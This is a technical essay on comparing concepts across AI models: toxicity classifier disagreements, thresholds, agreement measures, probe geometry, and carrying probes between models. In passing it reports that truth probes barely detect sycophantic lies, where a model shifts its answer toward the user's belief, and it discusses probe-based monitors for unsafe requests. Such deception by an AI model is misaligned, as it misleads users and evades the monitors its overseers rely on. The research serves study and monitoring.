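# How to judge whether two AI models share a concept with the same extension

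## What it means for two models to share a concept and its extension

In research on the inner workings of AI models, a concept is a reusable piece of information that turns up across many inputs, such as a dog, the color red, or words of praise. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it roughly this way in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and add that a model's concept need not match any category people have a name for. Researchers often want to know whether two models have the same concept, which also matters in practice. For example, Google's Perspective API, which has scored online comments for toxicity for years, closes at the end of 2026, and platforms that are replacing it with language models would like "toxic" to keep applying to the same comments. But two models can both have a recognizable concept of toxicity and still apply it to different comments.

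### Toxic comments, sarcasm and slurs

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had language models label 1.25 million news-site comments that human crowd raters had already labeled. The raters called 7.6% of the comments toxic. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, working from the raters' question and definitions, flagged 22%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, flagged 57%. Even if Qwen flagged every comment that Haiku did, the two models gave different answers on at least 35% of the comments.

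Much of Haiku's over-flagging comes from the word "you". Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. It flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

Sarcasm can also lead two equally accurate models to flag different posts as hateful. In *SarcasTraps*, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) labeled 479 posts from a Turkish discussion site as hateful or not and sarcastic or not, then ran several hate-speech classifiers on them. On the literal posts, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 88% of the time, and a version of BERTurk, a much smaller Turkish model that the researchers had trained on labeled hate speech, was right 82% of the time. On the 201 sarcastic posts, the two were about equally accurate (62% and 63%), but their error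 rates imply that GPT-4.1 flagged about 136 posts and BERTurk about 51, so they disagreed on at least 85 posts, or 42%. The same calculation for the literal posts gives a minimum disagreement of only 16%. The large models tended to flag harmless political sarcasm, while the small ones missed contempt expressed as mock praise.

Moderation systems can also disagree about how hateful a compliment is when it contains a slur. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems the same sentences, including some that compliment a group but refer to it with a slur. When the slur was one for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned hate scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation service returned scores between 0.018 and 0.142. Both systems averaged below 0.02 on compliments without slurs.

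### Extension and intension

The *extension* of a concept is the set of things it applies to. For a model, those things are inputs, so the extension of its concept "toxic" is the set of comments it classifies as toxic. The *intension* is the rule that determines what the concept applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* repeats the stock example of "human" and "featherless biped", which apply to the same creatures by different rules. In a world with other featherless two-legged animals, the two concepts would apply to different creatures.

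Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, described how to establish by experiment both the concept a word expresses and its extension. A linguist studies the German of one man, Karl, at one time, and finds out whether Karl will apply "Hund" to each thing in some region. Karl's responses sort the things into those he calls "Hund", those he refuses to call "Hund", and those on which he will not commit himself. The size of this last class measures how vague the word is for him. Suppose two linguists agree completely on the three classes for "Pferd", but one writes "horse" in the dictionary and the other writes "horse or unicorn". No actual animal can show which entry is right, because there are no unicorns. Carnap proposed describing a unicorn to Karl and asking whether he would call it "Pferd".

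Even complete agreement on an extension leaves the intension open until someone tests cases that do not actually occur. In Carnap's formal theory, a predicate's intension is an assignment of an extension to every possible state of the world. Possible cases are easy to test with language models, because a tester can write and submit any comment, whether or not anyone ever posted it. Yue and Vance's swap of "they" for "you" is a test of this kind, since it changes one thing about a comment and checks whether the label changes. If "intension" means the rule itself, even verdicts on every possible case would not fully determine it. For example, "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" necessarily cover the same figures, and two programs can compute the same function by different steps.

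Disagreement between two models seems to be better evidence that they follow different rules than agreement is that they follow the same one. But a few stray disagreements show very little, because they may be mistakes. Carnap allowed that Karl could make factual mistakes (about a fox at dusk, say), and models have their own version of these. When Yue and Vance ran Haiku a second time on some 60,000 comments, 2.4% of its flags changed. Patterned disagreements, like the effect of "you", are stronger evidence that the rules differ.

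### Relative to which inputs, and to which threshold

Carnap's linguist establishes the extension of "Hund" only "within a given region"; what Karl would say about things outside it remains a hypothesis. This restriction matters at least as much for models. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a concept as a function that takes an input and returns a number between 0 and 1, and they also treat a unit inside a network as a function from inputs to numbers. Whether the two functions match depends on the collection of inputs, so a claim that two concepts have the same extension is incomplete unless it states the range of inputs. They warn of a chest-X-ray model with a unit that appears to register lung opacity but in fact responds to a hospital's markings on the image. If the collection comes from a hospital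 where the marked patients are also the sick ones, "opacity" and "marking" have the same extension. If it also includes images from a second hospital, their extensions may differ.

Most models also return a score, not a verdict, much as people find some things to be better examples of a category than others. To get a set out of scores one needs a *threshold*. For a range of inputs $X$, a score $s$ and a threshold $t$, the extension is

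$$E = \{x \in X : s(x) > t\}$$

and it grows or shrinks as $t$ moves, with nothing else in the model changing. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's moderation service flags text from a score of about 0.40 and that Mistral's does so from 0.629. A comment with a score of 0.5 on both would count as hateful for one and not for the other. Oddly, it is Mistral's service, with the stricter threshold, that flags more of their hateful sentences, because its scores run so high (0.943 on average). The thresholds of two systems are not on a common scale, and setting both to the same number does not make them comparable.

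A fairer method is to let each model flag the same share of inputs. Yue and Vance did this too, counting each model's highest-scoring comments as flagged, up to the number the crowd had flagged. This removes the differences in overall flag rate, but all seven models still flagged non-toxic comments 3.3 to 5.1 times as often when the comments had at least four second-person words, such as "you", as when they had none. Thresholds explain a good part of the disagreement between models, but the models also rank comments differently.

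### What in a model has an extension

The most obvious candidate for the extension of a model's concept of toxicity is the set of comments it calls toxic when asked. But that set depends on how the question is asked. Fasching and Lelkes obtained both a hate score and a yes-or-no verdict from each language model, and the score at which the verdict changed to yes varied with the group in the sentence. For Mistral Large, it was around 0.4 when the sentence was about Christians and above 0.6 when it contained slurs for Black people, so no single threshold on the model's scores would reproduce its yes-or-no verdicts.

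The other candidates lie inside the model, and reaching them takes some vocabulary.

As a model processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called the input's *activation* at that layer. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A *direction* is a vector in this space along which a concept's presence seems to vary, so that inputs whose activations lie further along it are, say, more toxic. Barez and colleagues warn that finding such a direction does not show that it is the only way the model represents the concept, or that it captures the whole concept.

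A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to detect a property of the input from a model's activations. If $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, a linear probe computes the score $w \cdot h(x) + b$, where $w$ is a direction and $b$ is a constant. It labels the input positive when the score passes a threshold, and the inputs it labels positive form a second extension. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model relies on it.

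Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative example in which the probe gives the positive example the higher score. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and uses no threshold, so it does not by itself determine an extension.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active components out of a large dictionary. Each component, or *latent*, has an encoder, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the rebuilt activation. The inputs on which a latent is active are a third kind of extension. Someone proposes a name for the latent after looking at these inputs, whereas the concept for a probe is chosen beforehand.

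Finally, a *representational similarity score* is a single number that compares two models' activations on the same inputs. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. It isn't tied to a particular concept and doesn't separate inputs that fall under a concept from those that don't.

Even within one model, the answers, the probe's labels and the latent's activity may sort the same inputs differently. For example, a probe could label a sarcastic compliment toxic while the latent that someone has named "insults" stays inactive and the model answers "not toxic". Any of the three sortings from one model can be compared with any of the three from another, which gives nine possible pairs, so anyone who claims that both models mean the same thing by "toxic" has to specify which pair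 they are comparing.

### Measuring agreement between two extensions

Suppose two models, A and B, each flag 2% of inputs, and half of each model's flags are shared. Out of 10,000 inputs:

| | B flags | B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 100 | 100 |
| A does not flag | 100 | 9,700 |

The *agreement rate* is the share of inputs that both models classify the same way, here 9,800 in 10,000, or 98%. Almost all of these are inputs that neither model flagged, so the high rate does not show that the two extensions are nearly identical. The models would still have agreed on 96% of inputs if they had flagged none of the same ones.

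*Overlap*, or intersection over union, leaves out the inputs that neither model flags:

$$\frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A \cup E_B|} = \frac{100}{300} = \frac{1}{3}$$

*Cohen's kappa* keeps all the inputs but subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance from two models with these flag rates. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the chance agreement,

$$p_e = 0.02 \times 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.98 = 0.9608$$

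$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.98 - 0.9608}{1 - 0.9608} \approx 0.49$$

A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. The same table therefore gives 98% agreement, an overlap of one third and a kappa of 0.49, and for a rare concept the agreement figure is close to worthless. Yan and colleagues simulated a more extreme case, in which a concept is present in one input in a thousand and a unit is active on one in twenty. The concept and the unit agree on 95% of inputs, but their overlap is less than 2% and their kappa is about 0.03.

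The overlap is more informative than the agreement rate but harder to estimate. By the bounds that Yan and colleagues derive, 10,000 random inputs are enough to estimate the agreement rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The overlap in the table depends on only 300 of those inputs, so the same kind of bound gives it a margin of about 8 points.

Kappa measures how much two labelers disagree but not which items they disagree on, and this limitation matters more for edge cases. Yue and Vance proved that a labeler with a kappa of 0.9 against the crowd could still report a trend in toxicity anywhere from a fall of 1.30 percentage points per level of reply to a rise of 1.65. The crowd's own labels give a fall of 0.12. For comparison, Haiku's two runs agreed at a kappa of 0.93. Two models could score nearly that well even if all their disagreements were about sarcastic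 comments.

All these measures concern extension. Evidence about content, meaning whether two models respond to the same condition, can suggest the opposite. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) asked models whether slurs in social media posts, some of them quoted or sarcastic, were derogatory or reclaimed by the group in question, and had five of the models explain their answers. Every pair of models gave similar explanations, with BERTScore similarity above 0.9, but their labels diverged. BERTScore runs high for most texts on the same subject, so this similarity is weak evidence that the models follow a common rule and no evidence that their concepts have the same extension.

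"Having a concept" covers several abilities, which makes it harder to say whether two models share one. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) counts thirteen, and distinguishes between grouping instances, telling close neighbors apart, and judging how similar two things are. A system can sort instances into broad groups without being able to tell close neighbors apart. Researchers mostly compare two models using probes trained on one and applied to the other, matched SAE latents, similarity scores, or behavioral tests, and a good result on any of these is often treated as proof of a shared concept. We need to determine which of these methods bear on sameness of content, which on sameness of extension, and which on neither.

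## Why nearly identical directions can classify edge cases differently

Researchers often compare two models' concepts using a single number, such as a cosine of 0.95 between two directions or a correlation of 0.95 between two probes' scores. Even with a correlation that high, two probes with normally distributed scores disagree on one input in ten, and on more than one in three of the inputs near the boundary.

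### How often two linear classifiers disagree

Suppose that a probe on model A gives every input a score $s_A$, a probe on model B gives it a score $s_B$, and each probe labels an input positive when its score is above average. Suppose too that the scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$. Let $u$ and $v$ be the scores of A and B after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Then

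$$v = r\,u + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,z$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $u$. It is the part of B's score that A's score does not predict. Writing $r = \cos\theta$ turns this into $v = u\cos\theta + z\sin\theta$.

Now plot each input as the point $(u, z)$. Since $u$ and $z$ are independent and have the same variance, the cloud of points is round, and every direction from the origin is equally likely. A's boundary is the line $u = 0$. B's boundary is the line $v = 0$, which is A's line turned through the angle $\theta$. The inputs on which the probes disagree fill the two wedges between these lines. Each wedge takes up an angle $\theta$ out of a full turn of $2\pi$, so

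$$P(\text{disagree}) = \frac{2\theta}{2\pi} = \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

At a correlation of $r = 0.95$, the angle is 18.2 degrees and the disagreement rate is 10.1%. The rate falls slowly as $r$ approaches 1, because $\arccos(r)$ is then close to $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. Halving the rate requires reducing $1-r$ to a quarter of its value, and a rate of 1% requires $r = 0.9995$.

The disagreements are also concentrated near the boundary. For an input at a distance $|u|$ from A's boundary, B gives the other label with probability $\Phi(-r|u|/\sqrt{1-r^2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $r = 0.95$ this is 50% on the boundary itself, 22% a quarter of a standard deviation away and 0.1% one standard deviation away. Averaging over all the inputs within a quarter of a standard deviation gives

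$$\frac{\int_0^{0.25}\varphi(u)\,\Phi(-3.04u)\,du}{\int_0^{0.25}\varphi(u)\,du} \approx \frac{0.0351}{0.0987} \approx 0.36$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The same calculation for other correlations:

| Correlation of scores | Disagreement, all inputs | Disagreement within ¼ SD of A's boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 14% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 22% |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 7% |

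At a correlation of 0.95, a fifth of the inputs lie within a quarter of a standard deviation of A's boundary, and they account for about 70% of the disagreements. Among inputs more than one standard deviation from that boundary, the probes disagree on fewer than one in 5,000. Testing the two probes only on clear examples will therefore show almost perfect agreement.

The overall figures are even more misleading when scores form two clusters, one for inputs that have the property and one for inputs that don't, as real scores often do. If the clusters are equal in size, their centers are six within-cluster standard deviations apart, and the two probes' scores are unrelated within each cluster, the gap between the clusters alone produces a correlation of 0.90. The probes disagree on only 0.3% of inputs, since hardly any inputs are near the boundary. But among inputs within a quarter of that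 standard deviation of A's boundary, they disagree on about 32%.

The formula also puts both thresholds at the mean, so each probe flags half of the inputs. Most concepts that moderators care about are rarer than that. For example, Yue and Vance's crowd raters called 7.6% of comments toxic. If each probe flags its top 7.6% of inputs and the correlation stays at 0.95, the probes disagree on only 3.6% of inputs. But each probe rejects 24% of the inputs that the other flags, and the overlap of the two extensions is 0.62.

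### When the cosine is not the correlation

None of this required the two models to have the same activation space, because $r$ compares scores. A cosine compares directions, so both have to be in one space, either because the probes come from the same model or because someone has mapped one model's activations into the other's. Once there, let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the directions and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much the activations vary along each direction. The correlation of the scores is

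$$r = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

If the activations vary equally in all directions, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and cancels, so the correlation equals the cosine. Otherwise, some pairs of directions will have a correlation that differs from their cosine, possibly by a lot.

For example, take $w_A = (1, 0)$ and $w_B = (0.95, 0.31)$, whose cosine is 0.95. Let the two coordinates be uncorrelated, with variance 1 in the first and 25 in the second. Then

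$$r = \frac{0.95 \times 1}{\sqrt{1}\,\sqrt{0.95^2 \times 1 + 0.31^2 \times 25}} = \frac{0.95}{\sqrt{3.305}} \approx 0.52$$

and the classifiers disagree on just under a third of inputs (32.5%), where the cosine would have suggested a tenth. B's weight on the second coordinate is small, but that coordinate varies so much that it supplies 73% of the variance of B's score, and A's score does not depend on it at all.

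Cosine can also understate how often two classifiers agree. With variances of 25 and 1, the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have a cosine of 0, but their scores correlate at 24/26, or 0.92, and the classifiers agree on 87% of inputs.

Language models' activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that their data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in an 8,192-dimensional activation space. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect several kinds of truth and lying, then tested each probe on the other kinds. The cosine between two probes' directions explained 56% of the variance in how well one did on the other's data, measured by AUROC. The covariance-weighted cosine, the formula for $r$ above, explained 98%. This suggests that the plain cosine is the wrong measure to report, but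 it does not show how often two models agree, because all the probes were on one model and AUROC involves no threshold.

*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in word embeddings, likewise argues that high-variance directions dominate cosines between words and mask differences along other directions. A high average cosine between random activations, which researchers often cite as a sign of unevenness, is weaker evidence. According to *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), two random text activations in the middle layers of UniAR, a model that handles text and images, have an average cosine of 0.75. An offset common to all activations could produce that by itself, and subtracting the mean would remove it. The covariance describes the spread that remains.

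Because $\Sigma$ depends on the inputs used to compute it, two fixed directions can give closely correlated scores on one range of inputs and unrelated scores on another. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on one kind of ordinary true and false statement did well on the other kinds. But they were barely better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match what the user believes. Similarly, a correlation measured on literal comments may be a poor guide to the correlation on sarcastic ones.

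### One direction, two thresholds

Two probes can produce exactly the same scores and still have different extensions. Let both compute $u$, and let one flag inputs above the mean and the other flag inputs more than half a standard deviation above it. They disagree whenever $u$ falls between the thresholds:

$$P(0 < u < 0.5) = \Phi(0.5) - \Phi(0) \approx 0.19$$

The correlation and the cosine are both 1, and the two AUROCs are equal. Yet the probes give different labels to 19% of inputs.

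For a rarer concept, the same threshold shift changes fewer labels overall but removes a larger share of the positive ones. If the laxer probe flags 7.6% of inputs, raising the threshold by half a standard deviation changes the labels of 4.9% of inputs, and the stricter probe flags only 35% of the inputs that the laxer one did.

When two probes differ only in their thresholds, the stricter one never flags anything that the laxer one lets through. This makes such disagreements easy to diagnose, and matching the two flag rates, as Yue and Vance did, removes them. If Haiku and Qwen had ranked the comments identically, their flag rates of 22% and 57% would put their thresholds about 0.95 standard deviations apart on a normal scale. If there is an angle between the scores, the probes can still disagree after their flag rates are matched.

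### What identical outputs imply

Comparing two models' behavior might let us avoid the geometry. If they give the same outputs on every input, perhaps they must also have the same concepts inside. There is a theorem to this effect for a model's last layer.

A model's last layer computes an activation $h(x)$, a vector of $d$ numbers. A readout matrix $W$, with one row for each possible output, turns it into scores $W h(x)$. In a language model the possible outputs are tokens, the words and word fragments that could come next. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved that if two models with the same $d$ give identical scores on every input in a collection, there is a single invertible matrix $G$ such that

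$$h_B(x) = G\,h_A(x)$$

for all of those inputs. The theorem has two conditions. A's activations must span all $d$ dimensions, and both readout matrices must have rank $d$, which means that any change in the activation changes at least one score.

To prove this, let $L_A$ be a square matrix made of $d$ linearly independent rows of $W_A$, and let $L_B$ be the same rows of $W_B$. The rows of $L_B$ are also independent. If some combination of them were zero, the same combination of A's scores would be zero on every input, which cannot happen when A's activations span the space. Both matrices are therefore invertible. Since the scores are equal, $L_B h_B(x) = L_A h_A(x)$, and so $h_B(x) = L_B^{-1}L_A\,h_A(x)$.

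It follows that every linear probe on A has an exact counterpart on B, because

$$w \cdot h_A(x) = (G^{-\top}w)\cdot h_B(x)$$

The two probes give the same score to every input in the collection, so they have the same extension there at any shared threshold, even though their directions, $w$ and $G^{-\top}w$, may be very different. The angle between two concepts' directions can also change from one model to the other, but the correlation between the two concepts' scores stays the same, which is another reason to compare scores rather than directions.

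How much does this help with "toxic"? Less than it may seem. The theorem needs equal scores for the whole vocabulary. Two models that merely give the same yes-or-no verdict on every comment agree on one fact per comment, and a readout with one or two rows cannot have rank $d$ when $d$ is in the thousands. Nor does the result reach the middle layers, where researchers usually place their probes. (It does extend to models whose output probabilities are equal, with slightly more freedom in the readouts, and to readouts with a constant term, where the map between activations may include a shift.)

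Real models never match exactly, so the approximate version matters more. Suppose the average squared difference between the two models' score vectors is at most $\varepsilon^2$. Lee and Kondor showed that some linear map then takes A's activations to B's with an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2/\sigma_0^2$, where $\sigma_0$ is a positive lower bound on the smallest singular value of B's readout matrix. If a singular value is small, B's activations can change along some direction with little effect on the outputs. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\sigma_0$ is 0.01, the bound is 100, so A's mapped activations may differ greatly from B's along that direction.

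Even a small error changes how some edge cases are classified. Suppose that a probe's score on B equals its score on A plus independent normal noise with a tenth of the standard deviation of A's score. The map then accounts for 99% of the variance in B's score. The correlation is 0.995, so by the formula above about 3% of the labels still change, nearly all of them for cases close to the boundary.

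Without the rank condition, networks with identical outputs can differ far more in their hidden activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network, which computes a hidden activation $h = W_1x$ and an output $W_2h$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activations but not the output. Lee and Kondor's theorem also allows this change. But a hidden layer with more dimensions than the output needs can also carry information about the input that the second layer cancels or never uses, so the activations of two such networks need not be invertible linear transformations of each other. To demonstrate this, Braun and colleagues found an optimal solution in which the hidden activations of the training items form the outline of an elephant.

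They did much the same with a nonlinear network trained to recognize handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted digit to stay the same for every image in the training set.

These examples were constructed deliberately, and ordinary training does not produce such representations. Braun and colleagues suggest why. In their linear networks, the task and the training data fix the similarities between hidden activations in the solutions most robust to noise in the weights. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not have this effect, nor does good performance on new data. Two models may therefore have similar representations more because both were pushed toward robust solutions than because they compute the same function.

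### What identical representations imply

People who claim that two models share a concept more often infer similar classifications from similar activations than the reverse. A simple example shows how this inference can fail. Suppose two networks have the same hidden activation $h = (h_1, h_2)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are independent and normal with mean zero. Network A flags an input when $h_1 > 0$, and network B flags it when $h_2 > 0$. Any sensible similarity score for the two hidden layers is perfect, but the networks agree on only half of the inputs, the rate expected by chance. Braun and colleagues' analysis also covers this case, because a network's function can change entirely in the second layer while the hidden layer stays the same.

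One common comparison uses linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's, and a second correlates the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs. In simulations of both, how well the regression worked depended mainly on which type of solution the networks had found, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

There is nevertheless a sense in which equal representations do guarantee equal function. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ of an input $X$ as similar when each contains all the information about $X$ that the other does:

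$$I(X; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = I(X; Z_1 \mid Z_2) = 0$$

$I(X; Z_2 \mid Z_1)$ is the information that $Z_2$ adds about the input $X$ when $Z_1$ is already known. If $Z_2$ adds nothing about $X$, it cannot add anything about a task $Y$ whose answer is a function of $X$, such as whether a comment is toxic by some fixed definition. So the two representations are equally informative about every such task.

As Almudévar and Ortega note, equally informative representations give equal predictions only if each model has a perfect readout, which extracts all the available information about $Y$. In the example above, both networks have all the information about $h_1$ and $h_2$ but use different parts of it. Two models with the same information could classify inputs the same way, but the extension of each model's concept depends on how it actually classifies them.

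Almudévar and Ortega then limit the readouts to a chosen family, such as linear ones, and count only the information this family can use. The implication still holds if combining two members of the family always gives another member. They checked it on 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. For each pair, they mapped one layer's activations into the other's, ran the second network's readout on the result, and compared its accuracy with the accuracy on the original activations. As representational similarity approached 1, the chance that the accuracy ratio exceeded 0.95 also approached 1. The converse failed, because many pairs with quite different representations also had high ratios.

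An accuracy ratio is a lenient test of whether two readouts have the same extension. If the original readout is right on 90% of images and the mapped version on 85.5%, the ratio is 0.95, but the two could disagree on as many as 24.5% of images if they never erred on the same one. The experiments also did not include transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

If two representations are equally informative about a fine-grained task, they are equally informative about any coarser task derived from it, but the reverse does not always hold. In one experiment, when the 100 classes of an image dataset were merged into 20 broad ones, pairs of layers almost always looked more alike on the broad classes. Similarly, two models might both retain enough information to separate abuse from small talk, while only one retains enough to separate a slur from a quotation of that slur.

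### What nearly identical outputs imply

Two models trained for the same task usually have similar outputs. The natural measure of this similarity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their output probabilities, averaged over inputs. Training a classifier amounts to reducing the same divergence between its output probabilities and the true labels. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that the divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to relating their activations.

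Their construction gives every label a vector of length $\rho$, and each input's activation points closer to its own label's vector than to any other. The second model swaps the label vectors and moves the activations to match, so each input still points toward its own label but has different neighbors. As $\rho$ grows, both models put nearly all of the probability on the same label, and the divergence between their outputs approaches zero. In a simulation, it fell from 0.89 at $\rho = 3$ to 0.0001 at $\rho = 18$. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of activations are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001. Nielsen and colleagues saw a milder form of this mismatch in retrained image classifiers.

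Such models agree on every clear case. They would probably disagree on inputs between the clusters, because an unusual image of a truck may lie closer to the ships in one model and closer to the horses in the other. The theorem does not establish this, but it shows that closeness on typical inputs does not determine how the models arrange the space between those inputs.

For the extension of a concept, small divergence is still worth something. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that two models assign to "toxic", with a threshold of 0.5. On any single input the divergence is at least $2(p_A - p_B)^2$, by a standard inequality. If the models disagree on an input where $p_A$ is at least $\delta$ away from 0.5, then $p_A$ and $p_B$ differ by at least $\delta$. So if the average divergence is $D$, the share of such inputs is at most

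$$\frac{D}{2\delta^2}$$

With $D = 0.0001$, the models can disagree on at most 0.5% of inputs where A's probability is below 0.4 or above 0.6. For inputs where A's probability is below 0.49 or above 0.51, the limit rises to 50%. The guarantee is therefore useful for clear cases but too loose to be useful near the boundary.

The divergence can be small even when the models differ greatly internally, because it gives little weight to unlikely outputs. If one model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.999 and another gives it 0.99999, the divergence is about 0.004, although the log-odds differ by 4.6. A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), instead measures the squared difference between the models' logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities. It proves that a small enough logit distance forces the final activations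 to be nearly linear transformations of each other. A small logit distance also limits how much worse a linear probe for a concept can do on the second model than on the first.

The choice of measure had a large effect in one experiment. A teacher network was trained on pictures of birds labeled with both species and an attribute such as crest color, and students were then trained to imitate its species predictions. Students that minimized KL divergence were at least as accurate on species as the teacher, but linear probes on their activations identified the attribute hardly more often than a random guess among 33 options. Students that matched the teacher's logits kept much more of the attribute information, with probe accuracy 17 percentage points below the teacher's in one version. Two models can thus agree on species while only one represents crest color in a form that a linear probe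 can read.

### Boundaries that no single direction can express

So far, we have assumed that a concept's boundary is flat, so that one direction and one threshold describe it. But some concepts depend on how features combine. For example, a hostile phrase is an insult if sincere, and a compliment may be an insult if sarcastic. Let $a$ be $+1$ for hostile wording and $-1$ for friendly wording, and let $b$ be $+1$ for sincere comments and $-1$ for sarcastic ones. In this simplified picture, a comment is insulting exactly when $a = b$. No threshold on a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ separates the insulting comments from the rest, but the product $ab$ does, because it is $+1$ for insults and $-1$ for all other comments.

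Lee and Kondor tested this pattern by embedding two such features in a 64-dimensional space. A linear probe identified the cases with $a = b$ at chance level (a balanced accuracy of 0.501), while a quadratic probe, which can multiply coordinates together, classified every case correctly. In a more realistic test, they tried to detect when a model had either complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. A linear combination of a risk score and a refusal score had the wrong form for this rule but still reached an AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.976 when the classifier could also use the product of the two scores.

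Suppose that model A flags hostile wording, model B flags comments with $a = b$, and 5% of comments are sarcastic. Both models represent wording along the same direction, and a linear probe for wording reproduces B's labels on 95% of comments. The models disagree on the sarcastic 5%. Many of these comments may be far from A's boundary, since a gushing mock compliment has very friendly wording. This could partly explain why Metin and Keküllüoğlu's classifiers disagreed so often on sarcastic posts, though we can't tell from their error rates alone.

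### Telling the mechanisms apart

Five mechanisms can therefore separate the extensions of two concepts that look alike, and they leave different traces:

- An angle between the scores produces disagreements close to the boundary. They run in both directions, and they remain after both models are set to flag the same share of inputs.
- With different thresholds on the same score, one model's flags are a subset of the other's, and equal flag rates remove the disagreement.
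- Uneven variance shows up as a gap between the cosine of two directions and the correlation of their scores. The correlation has to come from the inputs of interest, because the variance may differ elsewhere.
- If the models have different readouts, matched probes may agree with each other but not with the models' own answers. Ying and colleagues found a related mismatch inside a single model: a direction that separated true from false statements in every domain they tried slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers when they used it to steer the model.
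- A nonlinear boundary tends to produce disagreements on a recognizable kind of input, such as sarcasm, including inputs that a linear probe places far from the boundary. A probe that can multiply features then predicts the model's answers better than a linear one.

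## Evidence from probes carried from one model to another

In *probe transfer*, researchers train a probe on model A and convert it to read model B's activations without using any labels from B. A toxicity probe transfers if it still scores toxic comments above harmless ones. Because this applies one decision rule to both models, it tests a particular concept more directly than a general comparison of their activations does. But the probe can rank comments well in both models and still put the boundary between toxic and harmless in different places.

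### Why a probe cannot simply be copied

A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate of the activation, so it can't be applied directly to a model with a different number of coordinates. Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 at each layer and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. The probe may not work even on a model of the same size, because training starts from random weights and nothing makes the 500th coordinate of one model correspond to the 500th coordinate of another. The linear-head theorem allows even two models with identical outputs to have their activations in different coordinates.

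Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, copied probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and activations with 4,096 coordinates. They trained the probes on activations from just before a model answers a multiple-choice trivia question. Some probes predicted which option the model would choose, and others predicted which option was correct. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.97 on their own model and 0.48, slightly worse than chance, on the other model. On one set of science questions, probes for the correct option averaged 0.20 when copied from Llama to Mistral, which means they ranked most pairs of examples in the wrong order.

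Copying a probe works much better between two versions of one model, though not perfectly. The same researchers trained probes on two Qwen2.5 models to tell unsafe requests from safe requests that resemble them. They then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples, half of which taught the models to refuse. The copied probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC on the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.05 to 0.08 on the 7-billion-parameter model.

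### Fitting a map between two activation spaces

The most common remedy is to run the same texts through both models and use regression to find an affine map that predicts A's activations from B's:

$$h_A(x) \approx M\,h_B(x) + b$$

Substituting this into the probe's score gives

$$w \cdot h_A(x) + c \;\approx\; (M^\top w)\cdot h_B(x) + (w \cdot b + c)$$

The carried probe therefore has the direction $M^\top w$. Carrying a probe from A to B uses the transpose of a map from B to A.

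A *steering direction*, a vector added to a model's activations to push its output toward a concept, carries over by a different rule. If A's activation changes by $\delta$, the corresponding change in B is $N\delta$, where $N$ is the matrix of a map fitted from A to B. The two rules give the same vector if $N = M^\top$, as with a rotation, but this equality generally doesn't hold for regression maps fitted separately.

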